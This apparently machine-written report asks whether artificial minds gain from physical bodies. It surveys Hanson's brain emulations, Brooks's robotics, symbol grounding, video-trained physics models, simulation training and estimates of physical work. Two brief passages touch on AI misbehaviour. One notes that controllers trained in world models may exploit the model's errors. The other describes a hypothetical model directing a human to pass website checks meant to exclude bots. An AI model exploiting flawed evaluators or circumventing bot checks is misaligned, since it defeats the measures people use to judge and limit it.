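# Do artificial minds gain anything from having a physical body?

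## What counts as a body, and what it is compared with

An artificial mind is a computer system that takes in information, reasons about it and decides what to do. Most of these systems today run in data centres and exchange text, images and commands with people and other programs. Engineers can also connect one to a robot, so that it sees through cameras and acts through arms, legs or wheels. Since the 1940s researchers have discussed whether a machine needs a body like this to become intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson later asked how many artificial minds would have any use for a body if they could already do whatever people do.

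### Bodies and computers

In this report, a body is a physical machine with sensors and moving parts, through which a mind perceives and acts in one place. The computer that runs the mind is not part of the body, even when it sits inside the robot's chest. Every mind runs on physical hardware, so if a rack of computers counted as a body, every artificial mind would have one and there would be nothing to compare. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecast an economy of computer copies of human brains, which he calls ems, most of them living in virtual reality. He writes in the *Introduction* that even these minds exist only while someone pays for computers, energy, cooling, real estate and communication lines.

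In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a related distinction between situated and embodied systems. A system is situated if the state of its surroundings directly influences what it does, and embodied if it has a physical presence and its actions immediately affect its own sensations. An airline reservation system is situated, since its answers change as its database changes, but it isn't embodied because it interacts with the world only through messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of the time was embodied, since it had to correct for gravity and noise, but it wasn't situated because it went through the same programmed motions whatever object was in front of it. Neither is a mind with a body, since the reservation system has nothing to move and no mind perceives anything through the robot.

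The alternative to an artificial mind with a body is a software instance, which is one copy of an artificial mind running on general-purpose computers without a body of its own.

### Ways of having a body, or doing without

The most familiar kind of embodied artificial mind runs on a computer inside its own robot, as a self-driving car's software does. It can react without waiting for a network, but the robot has to carry and power the computer.

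The mind can also run elsewhere and control the robot over a link. Engineers call this teleoperation, whether the controller is a person or a program. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, carried a television camera, while a computer outside the robot analysed the pictures and planned the moves. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, notes that the best-known early mobile robots all worked like this, which let their builders use the most powerful computers they could get. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested the same for minds copied from brains. The brain hardware would stay more or less where it was and operate distant bodies, up to the distance at which communication became too expensive relative to the hardware.

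A simulated body, unlike a physical one, is produced by software. The software models the body and a room around it, supplies what the body would see and feel, and moves the body as the mind commands. Nothing outside the computer moves, so a mind with a simulated body is still a software instance.

A software instance can also leave the physical work to others by ordering parts, sending a job to a factory's machines, or paying a person to go and look at something. Brooks's reservation system is a modest example. It only passes messages, but passengers travel to other cities as a result.

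These arrangements can be combined. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a virtual "central station" surrounded by portals. Inside the station, the visitor has a simulated body. When the visitor steps through a portal, their link switches to a robot at a real location.

### Copying, pausing and moving

A software instance is a strong competitor to a robot because it consists of data, which can be copied. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) explains that an operator can load an existing emulated mind onto a blank computer and get a second mind with the same memories and habits, which then develops separately. He concludes that a business could train one worker and then make millions of copies.

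To pause a mind, the operator likewise saves its state, gives the computer another job, and later resumes the mind where it left off. To move it, the operator sends the data over a communication line. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience, so an em whose computer is destroyed need lose no more than about five minutes. He also expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster, so the same budget could buy one fast mind or many slow ones. Companies that serve today's AI models already run many instances of one network at once to answer different users.

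In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson compared an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy who works for eight hours and then ends. The copy needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work.

A mind inside a robot is also data, so its owner can copy, save and transmit it in the same way, but cannot do this with the robot itself. In a 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who is copied a thousand times each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of two-hour workdays. Copying the minds takes few resources, but a thousand simultaneous repairs need a thousand bodies, and when 999 of the copies end, their bodies take up space until somebody uses them again. Hanson told the story to make a point about leisure and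 did not count the robots.

Easy copying has a drawback for the mind being copied. A thief who steals one copy can make any number of others and put them to work. In 1994 Hanson thought that uploads, his word at the time for ems, might therefore prefer physical bodies with "skulls" that destroy their contents when someone breaks in. This is an argument for keeping the mind inside a sealed machine, which doesn't need arms or legs.

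### Functional and economic advantages

People who argue for bodies often treat two different claims as one. A body gives a functional advantage if it lets the mind do or learn something it otherwise could not. It gives an economic advantage if the result is worth more than it costs.

A body can give an artificial mind a new ability without being worth the money, and the reverse is also possible. A robot that clears drains does something a software instance cannot do by itself, but it is a poor purchase if the software instance could phone a human plumber who does the job for less. Another robot may do only what a software instance could get done by hiring people, and still pay for itself because it is cheaper than they are.

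A body could give artificial minds a real functional advantage in learning even if few bodies were needed. Suppose a mind learns something from having a body that no recording could teach it. If its operator can copy what it has learned, a few robots might be enough to teach a very large number of instances that have no body.

### Trained models and brain emulations

A body would mean different things to the two kinds of mind in the comparison. A trained model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function. A training program has adjusted the function's internal numbers, using large amounts of text, images and other data, until its outputs are useful. Most trained models have never had a body, so any information they have about weight or balance comes from that data. Researchers disagree about how well this connects the models' words to the things those words stand for, a connection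 known as grounding.

Making a brain emulation, or em, is still hypothetical. According to Hanson, it would require a scan of a particular human brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell responds to incoming signals by sending outgoing ones and changing its own state, and computers fast enough to run all the cells together. If the scan and the models are good enough, the em behaves as that person would.

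An em would therefore start with a lifetime of bodily experience. It would already know how to tie a knot and would lack only the hands to do it, which it would probably miss. Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, but he thought one with even very crude fingers, and eyes or ears, could earn a living writing novels or doing mathematics.

His forecast assumes that emulation arrives well before other forms of AI reach human level. He told io9 that, at the rate of progress veterans of the field reported to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. His forecast looks much less plausible now, because trained models already do a good deal of desk work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's points about copying and cost apply fairly well to trained models, but those that depend on human psychology, such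 as the wish for pleasant surroundings, may not apply at all.

### From Turing to *The Age of Em*

The mathematician Alan Turing considered the question before artificial intelligence was a field. In *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948, he discussed building an imitation man, with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers for the parts outside the brain. He thought learning languages was a promising area for a thinking machine, but in a passage Brooks quotes, he wrote that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He therefore settled on games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Brooks reads this as a concession to the technology of the day, and the quotation supports that reading because Turing's objection was about feasibility.

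Two years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) left the matter open. He proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. Without legs it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and the orders it could obey would be mostly intellectual, but he did not expect this to spoil its education. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that teaching needs only some means of communication in both directions. Keller had hands and a sense of touch, though, so her case shows that a pupil can learn without some of the senses, but not that a pupil can learn without a body.

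Turing closed the paper with two possible starting points. One was to teach the machine an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give it "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English the way one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried.

According to Brooks, the field mostly took the abstract route for the next three decades. Its few mobile robots built a model of the room and planned inside it, and they moved very slowly as a result. From about 1984, Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several others tried a different approach. Brooks's robots had no central model. Each layer of the control system linked sensors to motors and produced one behaviour, and he added new layers on top of working ones. In one robot, Allen, one layer used sonar to avoid people walking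 about, while a higher layer chose where to go. Brooks concluded that a complete internal model of the world is both unobtainable and unnecessary, and that anyone who wants to test ideas about intelligence should build complete agents with real sensors in changing surroundings.

Brooks, however, had compared one way of controlling a robot with another, not a mind with a body against the same mind without one. He himself remarked that explicit experiments with controls were rare in robotics and AI. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted his demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that the environment had to be physical. It argued that an operating system or a database would do, and that experiments there take less money, effort and expertise. Brooks's ideas have still lasted. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a commentary on current work on AI with bodies,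 traces many of the field's principles back to him, including the idea that surroundings shape how a system thinks as well as how it moves.

Hanson began with minds that already work, so his question was an economic one. In 1994 he argued that handling objects would long remain a big part of useful work, and that human brains are especially good at it compared with the software people write. The transcript of his 2012 talk is hard to parse on this point, but he seems to say that maybe 80 percent of the work would take place at virtual desks and that maybe 20 percent of ems would do physical work. Their bodies could be quite unlike human ones, since people, he pointed out, already treat a car or a bulldozer as if it were part of them. In the book's *Introduction* he writes only that most ems "work and play in virtual reality" and that a minority have robot bodies.

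Hanson describes the virtual office as a pleasant place. Ems there do jobs like engineering and finance, while those in robot bodies assemble and clean. Nobody in virtual reality needs to eat, wash or take medicine. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes a passage from the book in which the shared rooms look like offices, bars and parks, because familiar rooms prompt the behaviour that suits them. Colleagues can meet without moving their hardware if signals pass between their computers faster than they can react. For ems that run a thousand times faster than a human brain, a speed Hanson takes to be typical, the computers must be within 15 kilometres of each other. A robot body that felt natural to a mind that fast would be about two millimetres tall.

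Hanson (2026) returned to the scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk recorded ten years after the book. The 20 percent is still a guess, which he made in 2012 without a calculation, about how much of the work in a rich and heavily automated economy would still be physical. He expects many billions of ems, so if one in five had its own robot, there would be billions of robot workers.

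## Learning about the world with a body, from recordings, or in simulation

Unlike an em, a trained model does not start with memories of weight, heat and balance, so it has to learn about them. Several philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have argued that this requires a body, and that a system with only text or recordings can produce sensible sentences without understanding them. If they are right, no amount of extra text can make up for the lack of a body. Otherwise, a body is one of several sources of information, and its owner has to decide whether it is worth having.

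### The argument for a body

The argument combines three claims: that words get their meaning from contact with the things they stand for, that this contact must include acting on things as well as observing them, and that the action must take place in the physical world.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) argued that the output of a program which handles symbols purely by their shape means something to the user, as a book does to its reader, but nothing to the program. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. That person would go from one meaningless string to the next forever. An adult might just manage to learn Chinese from the same dictionary, as codebreakers decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on a first language and on experience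 of the world.

Harnad also sketched a solution. When someone sees a horse, the mind keeps a kind of copy of the pattern of light on the eye, which is enough to judge how alike two horses look. It then learns to reduce many such copies to the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once the mind has learned a few names this way, it can learn others from sentences. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told that it is a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the features. He also mentions a history of behaviour towards objects, but most of the scheme would work without a body, using a fixed camera and a good learning program.

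The best-known evidence that watching is not enough comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs into a lighted carousel. The active kitten in each pair walked freely, and its movements drove a mechanism that carried the passive kitten around. Both saw much the same things, but only the active kitten saw the view change because of its own steps. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

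Held's group found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those who moved around in a wheelchair did not, even when they controlled the chair themselves. This suggests that the walkers had learned specifically how the view changes when their own legs move. That is a skill in controlling a body, which is very different from understanding what a cliff is.

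Other laboratories had trouble repeating the results. Some found that people wearing prisms adapted equally well when somebody else moved them, and a few found adaptation without any movement. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some of their passive kittens toy cars to watch, racing round a track. Kittens that paid attention to the cars could later tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one, so the original passive kittens may simply have been bored. The passive kittens also had bodies and could turn their heads, so the carousel experiment compared two kinds of bodily experience. Its results do not apply directly to a neural network that has had neither.

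The claim about the physical world comes mainly from Brooks, whose robots repeatedly sensed the room itself. *Intelligence without Robots* objected that an artificial environment might work as well.

### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) rejects the thesis that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. He counts bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, and says that his reasoning applies equally to the ability to move.

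Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything or had mental images. His first example is a system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless someone can show what prevents it. He therefore considers theories that would rule out a pure thinker. One is that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which may well be true of the concept of red but probably not of the concept of two. Others are that all thought partly consists of relations to the environment or of processes in the body. In each case, he accepts that some thoughts depend on these things but finds little support for the claim that all thoughts do.

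He concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or practical ideas such as walking and dancing, and that it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about water or Barack Obama as particular things, because nothing would connect it to them. Language solves part of this problem, because other people's use of the word "Obama" goes back, through a chain of causes, to Obama himself. A system that takes in enough text can therefore refer to him, as readers who have never met him do.

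Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview, and a critic can reject its first step by denying that thought without any senses is really conceivable. Even if a pure thinker is possible, an engineer still needs to know how hard it would be to build and how useful it would be in a kitchen. Chalmers's remarks on whether sensing improves thinking are more helpful here. OpenAI tested GPT-4, a language model, on law exams and similar papers with and without image processing, and the scores were equal or nearly so. Chalmers expects this to hold in general for powerful models if both kinds get the same information, for example through written descriptions of everything the images show. But nobody can write out everything a hand feels when it ties a shoelace. If Chalmers is right in principle, the practical question is which information a body provides that text and recordings leave out.

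Harnad's dictionary comparison may also not fit today's systems well. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the grounding problem he raised applied to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, the technology he hoped would help to solve it. They argue that a network trained only on text can have internal states that refer to things outside language. Harnad does not accept this. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, he holds that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things through sensing and moving. He suggests that their answers seem deep partly because of constraints built into human language, which show up when a system learns from enough of it.

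### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between Harnad and Chalmers. They accept that symbols need a consistent causal connection to something outside themselves, but deny that this something has to be physical. A database, a website or a game has its own rules, and an agent's actions fail when it gets them wrong. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, psychologists who study grounding do not assume that only the body can ground concepts, since a person's situation and regularities of the environment, such as gravity, also contribute.

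Ma and Narayanan collect five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that together satisfy all of them: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent without a body can have each of these properties.

Ma and Narayanan define motivation as ranking some states of the world above others and moving towards the better ones. Some biologists and neuroscientists tie this to survival, since a living body must keep its temperature and chemistry within limits. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a designer could set an equally demanding goal in a digital one. But their example of how a language model acquires a sense of better and worse is training on the preferences of humans, who have bodies and feel hunger and pain. The example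 shows that a model can take over values from creatures with bodies, but leaves open where values would come from without such creatures.

Language models have learned from the statistics of text to predict text well enough to pass for people in conversation. This does not show that prediction in general needs no grounding, because predicting how someone will describe a falling cup is easier than predicting where the pieces will land. Text helps predict where they will land only to the extent that somebody has written about similar accidents.

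Ma and Narayanan argue that understanding causes requires interaction, because an agent has to change something and observe the result. A program does this when it edits a file and runs it again, and the only physical thing involved is the hardware it runs on. This seems right, but such a program learns the causal rules of software, which are unusually clean. Ma and Narayanan do not show that skill with these rules carries over to physical problems such as wet floors and loose screws.

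The argument about learning from experience relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. Such programs have surpassed people at chess and Go without touching a board. But in both games the rules are completely known and the score is exact, which is not true of most problems outside games. Another example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not fit the argument. It learned mainly from protein structures that researchers had spent decades measuring by hand and with instruments in laboratories.

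Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence requires grounding is also weaker than their argument that it does not require a body. To show that a body is unnecessary, they need only show that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence. To show that grounding is necessary, they would have to establish that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that depend on it, but they argue only that prediction alone would satisfy none of their five definitions.

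Ma and Narayanan illustrate their position with an imaginary language model that has to earn money on the internet. It writes and sells software, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human, acting strictly on the model's instructions, moves the money and passes identity checks and website tests meant to exclude bots. Ma and Narayanan conclude that the task needs no embodiment. It would be more accurate to say that the model uses the human's body for the parts that need one. They also assume, in a footnote, that computation costs almost nothing.

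Their most important concession concerns physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects move, tip and slip. They say an intelligent agent doesn't need it if its environment is not physical, and that a system could in theory learn it from images and sound. But they think this would be extremely inefficient compared with having a body, which "may be the only tractable way". They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a consistent artificial world is so hard to build. That forecast already looks doubtful for desk work, where language models are well ahead of robots. The concession is serious for physical skill, because anyone deciding whether to pay for a robot cares far more about what is tractable than about what is possible in principle.

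Someone can think that models lack grounding without thinking that a body would be enough to give them general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists grounding as one of 23 requirements and argues that progress on one is not progress on the others.

### How well models know what bodies feel

If language alone leaves something out, this should show in how models handle words for smells, textures and movements. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick explains how researchers can test whether grounding matters for a task. They compare the concepts of a model trained only on text with those of a grounded model, and if they find no measurable difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for that task. According to Chalmers, Pavlick's group and others found that the two kinds of model arrange concepts of colours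 and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern.

The largest comparison with people had more mixed results. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,442 English words that thousands of volunteers had rated on 18 scales in two earlier surveys. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, had no direct link to a sense or a movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body, such as the torso or the foot. The researchers gave the same instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, and ran each four times.

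They then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less well than two people agree with each other. Each comparison paired one model with one scale. They found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales unrelated to the senses, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the results on the senses and movement. A second analysis looked at how the ratings grouped the words. Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses. The models were again closest to people on the scales unrelated to the senses. The OpenAI models did clearly worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

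Training on images seems to bring a model's ratings of words closer to people's. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported that human and model ratings on the visual scale had a correlation of 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which also learned from images. (A correlation of 1 would mean that model and people put the words in the same order.) Across the 18 scales, GPT-4 improved most on those closely related to vision in people's ratings. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI did not disclose, so the comparison only suggests that the images were responsible. If they were, the improvement came from still pictures taken by somebody else, and no robot was involved.

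A model can make up much of the remaining difference from text. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave a small OpenAI model further training on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on others. The correlation between how the model and people grouped the test words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's grouping of words by movement, from about 0.11 to 0.35. Training the model instead on questions and answers about sensory matters hardly improved its ratings, so the model trained on ratings may have learned how people fill in a particular rating form more than what things feel like.

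*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that when models freely produced associations for abstract concepts, these correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, while agreement among people was above 0.9. The models did better when asked for ratings, so questionnaires make them look more human than free association does.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value such experiments mainly as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. This is a sensible use. People born blind understand colour words in much the same way as sighted people do, so people can talk competently about an experience they haven't had. And a model could represent exactly how strongly people associate "kick" with the foot and still be unable to kick a ball or predict where it would go.

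### Learning physics from video

Video contains much that people never write down. A network trained on videos of thousands of objects falling, rolling and disappearing behind other objects can learn to predict what comes next. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested how much intuitive physics V-JEPA, a network from Meta, learns this way in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts missing. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing parts, so it doesn't have to predict every leaf and shadow.

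The test came from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. The researchers showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for instance, an object might pass behind a screen and never come out. They counted an answer as correct when the network's prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. V-JEPA was right 98 percent of the time on one set of clips, though it did less well on others. A version trained on a single week of video still beat chance, while language models that could process video performed close to chance. So a network can learn some physical intuition from fairly little video, without a body, which weakens Ma and Narayanan's remark about tractability.

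Models have done worse on harder tests. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), which uses more complicated scenes, most systems scored near 50 percent, about what guessing would give, while people made almost no mistakes. *Thinking in Space* (2024) tested models on more than 5,000 questions about distances, sizes and routes in videos of rooms. People scored 79 percent and the best model about 45. Late in 2025, a model called Cambrian-S had a reported gain of about 30 percentage points on the same test after training on about 590,000 more examples of spatial questions. These results are for systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do much better. The more lasting finding is that Cambrian-S improved through training on more and better-chosen examples, without a robot.

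Video usually lacks a record of the commands behind a movement. It can show a hand closing on a cup, but not how hard the fingers pressed or what signal moved them. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) measured how much robot experience it takes to add this information. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second part on fewer than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included the arms' movements, to predict how the scene would change after a given movement.

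For each task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, makes the first movement, then looks again and replans. The researchers ran it on robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position.

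A single arm working day and night could record 62 hours in under three days, which supports the idea that a few bodies could teach a very large number of minds. The result also partly supports Held and Hein. The network was like their passive kitten until somebody showed it which movements produce which changes, but after a great deal of watching, it needed only a little of this training. However, picking up cups is one of the easiest things hands do.

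### Practising in a simulated body

Engineers can also let a controller learn from its own mistakes in a computer simulation. They usually use a physics engine, a program that stores the position, speed, mass and shape of each part of a robot and of the objects around it. Many times per simulated second, the engine calculates the forces on each part and moves everything slightly. The controller, normally a neural network, receives simulated sensor readings and sends back motor commands. A training program scores the result, for example by how far the robot has walked without falling, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, faster than real time, and falls don't damage any hardware.

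A controller trained in this way often performs worse on a real robot, sometimes failing outright, because it has adapted to a floor, a motor and a camera that exist only in the program. This loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap. One remedy is domain randomisation. Ordinary training looks for the controller that scores highest under one fixed group of simulator settings, such as friction, weights, delays and lighting. Domain randomisation draws new settings for each attempt and looks for the controller with the highest average score, so the controller cannot rely on any exact value. If the range of settings is wide enough, the real world is like one more variation of the simulation, and a controller with a memory can work out from its first few movements which variation it is in.

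In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a controller to turn a block in the fingers of a robot hand, using about a hundred years of simulated practice and none on the real hand. A controller trained in randomised simulations typically managed 13 turns in a row on the real hand before it dropped the block or got stuck, while one trained without any variation typically managed none. Randomised training takes longer, and a controller that must cope with every kind of floor will be more cautious than one trained for a single floor.

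Randomisation works best where the physics engine has the right equations and only the numbers in them are uncertain. The equations are simple for a rigid object flying through the air, but much harder when things touch. In a collision, forces rise from zero to a large value within about a thousandth of a second, and a small error in position can decide whether a finger catches an edge or slides past it. Friction depends on dust, moisture and wear, which engines usually reduce to one or two numbers. Cloth, cables and food are even harder to simulate, because they can bend and stretch in a practically unlimited number of ways, and an accurate calculation may be too slow for training. Legged robots have transferred well from simulation partly because their feet touch fairly firm ground for short periods, whereas a hand folding a shirt is in constant contact with something soft.

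Engineers can train a network, called a world model, to predict what a body would see next after a given action, instead of writing equations. According to Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a world model combines a compressed internal representation of the surroundings with predictions of the results of different actions, so that a system can reject a bad action without trying it. One example is the part of V-JEPA 2 that learned from robot recordings.

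In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, whose world model learned to predict the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. A controller then practised only inside these predictions, never in the game. When tested in the real game, it did obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. As with V-JEPA 2, only a small share of the recordings needed to include actions. The world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions from 100 hours of play that included the players' inputs, and the rest could be plain video.

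Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates such worlds from a written description at 24 frames per second and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. Three months later, the company placed SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, in worlds newly generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way and follow instructions. SIMA 2 controls its simulated body with a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it never has to deal with friction when using its hands. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3 that produces laser distance measurements as well as camera images. Waymo uses it to rehearse events that its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado.

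World models avoid the simplified equations of physics engines, but they learn what scenes look like, and a scene can look right when the forces in it are wrong. A controller that practises inside a world model may also learn to exploit the model's errors. The model's predictions therefore have to be checked against real robots. Google DeepMind's robotics team did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot. Their video model could predict which of eight controllers would do better than the others. This helps engineers choose between controllers, but they still have to run the best one on the robot to find out whether it is good enough.

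*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that standard simulators made robot learning easier to measure and quicker to improve, but that good scores in them did not establish that physical robots would work reliably. It found no evidence in the literature of robots that work unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

### Whether robot experience helps with anything else

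All of this concerns physical skill. A body would be much more useful to a trained model if lifting and dropping things also made it better at other tasks, such as mechanical design, or at reasoning in general.

There is good evidence that what a model learns from text and images can help it control a body. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes how robot control models, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, use what they learned from text and pictures on the web. Chalmers notes that researchers found it surprisingly easy to adapt a language model to control a body with brief further training. He takes this as a sign that knowing facts about an action and knowing how to do it are closely related in such systems.

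There seems to be no good test of whether what a model learns from robot data helps it with other work. The nearest published result is discouraging. In *PaLM-E*, Driess and colleagues (2023) trained language models of several sizes on a mix of robot data and pictures with text. The smallest model lost 87 percent of its performance at generating language, while the largest lost about 4 percent. These losses show how easily new training overwrites old skills in a small network. They don't settle whether robot experience has any value, because robot data made up only about 9 percent of the mix and nobody tested the models on questions where an intuitive sense of how objects behave should help.

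A proper test would repeat the carousel experiment with software. One copy of a model would control a robot. A second copy would receive the same video and sensor readings, but not the commands, and would have no influence on what happens. Researchers would then give both copies the same tests in subjects such as mechanics, design and planning. A third copy with a simulated body would show whether the physical world matters or only the chance to act. The main obstacle is the amount of robot data. The effect of a few dozen hours of robot experience would be hard to detect in a model that has learned from a million hours of video, and nobody yet has a million hours from robots.

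## Work that only physical action can do, and what it is worth

A robot body lets an artificial mind move pipes, crops, parcels and hospital patients, which software cannot do by itself. This is useful even if the mind learns nothing from having a body. Nobody seriously disputes this advantage, the plainest functional one a body offers, but people disagree about how much of the world's work requires physical action and what that work will be worth when cognitive work becomes cheap.

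Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The physical part relies on effectors, things that change the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but it cannot replace them. They illustrate this with baseball in an article for general readers, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. A batter with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls because they are out of reach or too fast for the batter's arms.

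Kording and Marinescu count more than manual labour as physical work. They include surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, which are mentally demanding but have to be done in person. Surgery has to be physical because it involves cutting tissue, whereas a lawyer's presence in court matters mainly because of how other people respond to it.

### How much work is physical

Most estimates start with the opposite question of how much work people could do from home. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated this for the United States using worker surveys from O\*NET, a government-sponsored database that describes nearly a thousand occupations. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its average worker used email less than once a month or most of its workers were outdoors every day. They found that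 people could do 37 percent of jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they regarded 37 percent as an upper bound. Across 85 other countries, the same classification gave lower shares in poorer ones.

Most occupations mix desk work with other work, so later studies have counted tasks. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to classify every task description in O\*NET by whether a person could do the task remotely. GPT-4o classified 34 percent of tasks as remote. But only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classified this way, so even jobs with plenty of computer work usually include an important task that must be done at a particular place.

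The result depends heavily on how researchers define digital work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, also used GPT-4o to label tasks, and weighted each task by its relevance, frequency and importance. It classed an occupation as digital if more than 60 percent of the weighted tasks were digital, so a job that is one-third physical can count as digital. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) was much stricter. It kept only tasks that people can finish on a computer and do more than monthly, in occupations that mainly involve computers. That left 2,131 of 18,796 tasks, or about 11 percent. This figure underestimates the total work that software could do, because the rule about occupations excludes tasks such as a builder's invoices.

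*Agents, robots, and us*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, concludes that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* reports the split as 44 percent for software agents and 13 percent for robots. Physical work makes up a larger share than that 13 percent, which covers only what robots could do with the technology of 2025. The 43 percent left to people includes physical tasks too difficult for those robots. McKinsey describes its figures as technical potential and says that adoption may take decades.

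Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) studied what employers actually allow. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, they trained a language model to find offers of remote work in nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries. They count a job as offering remote work if the employee can work remotely at least one day a week, so the employee may still spend four days on site.

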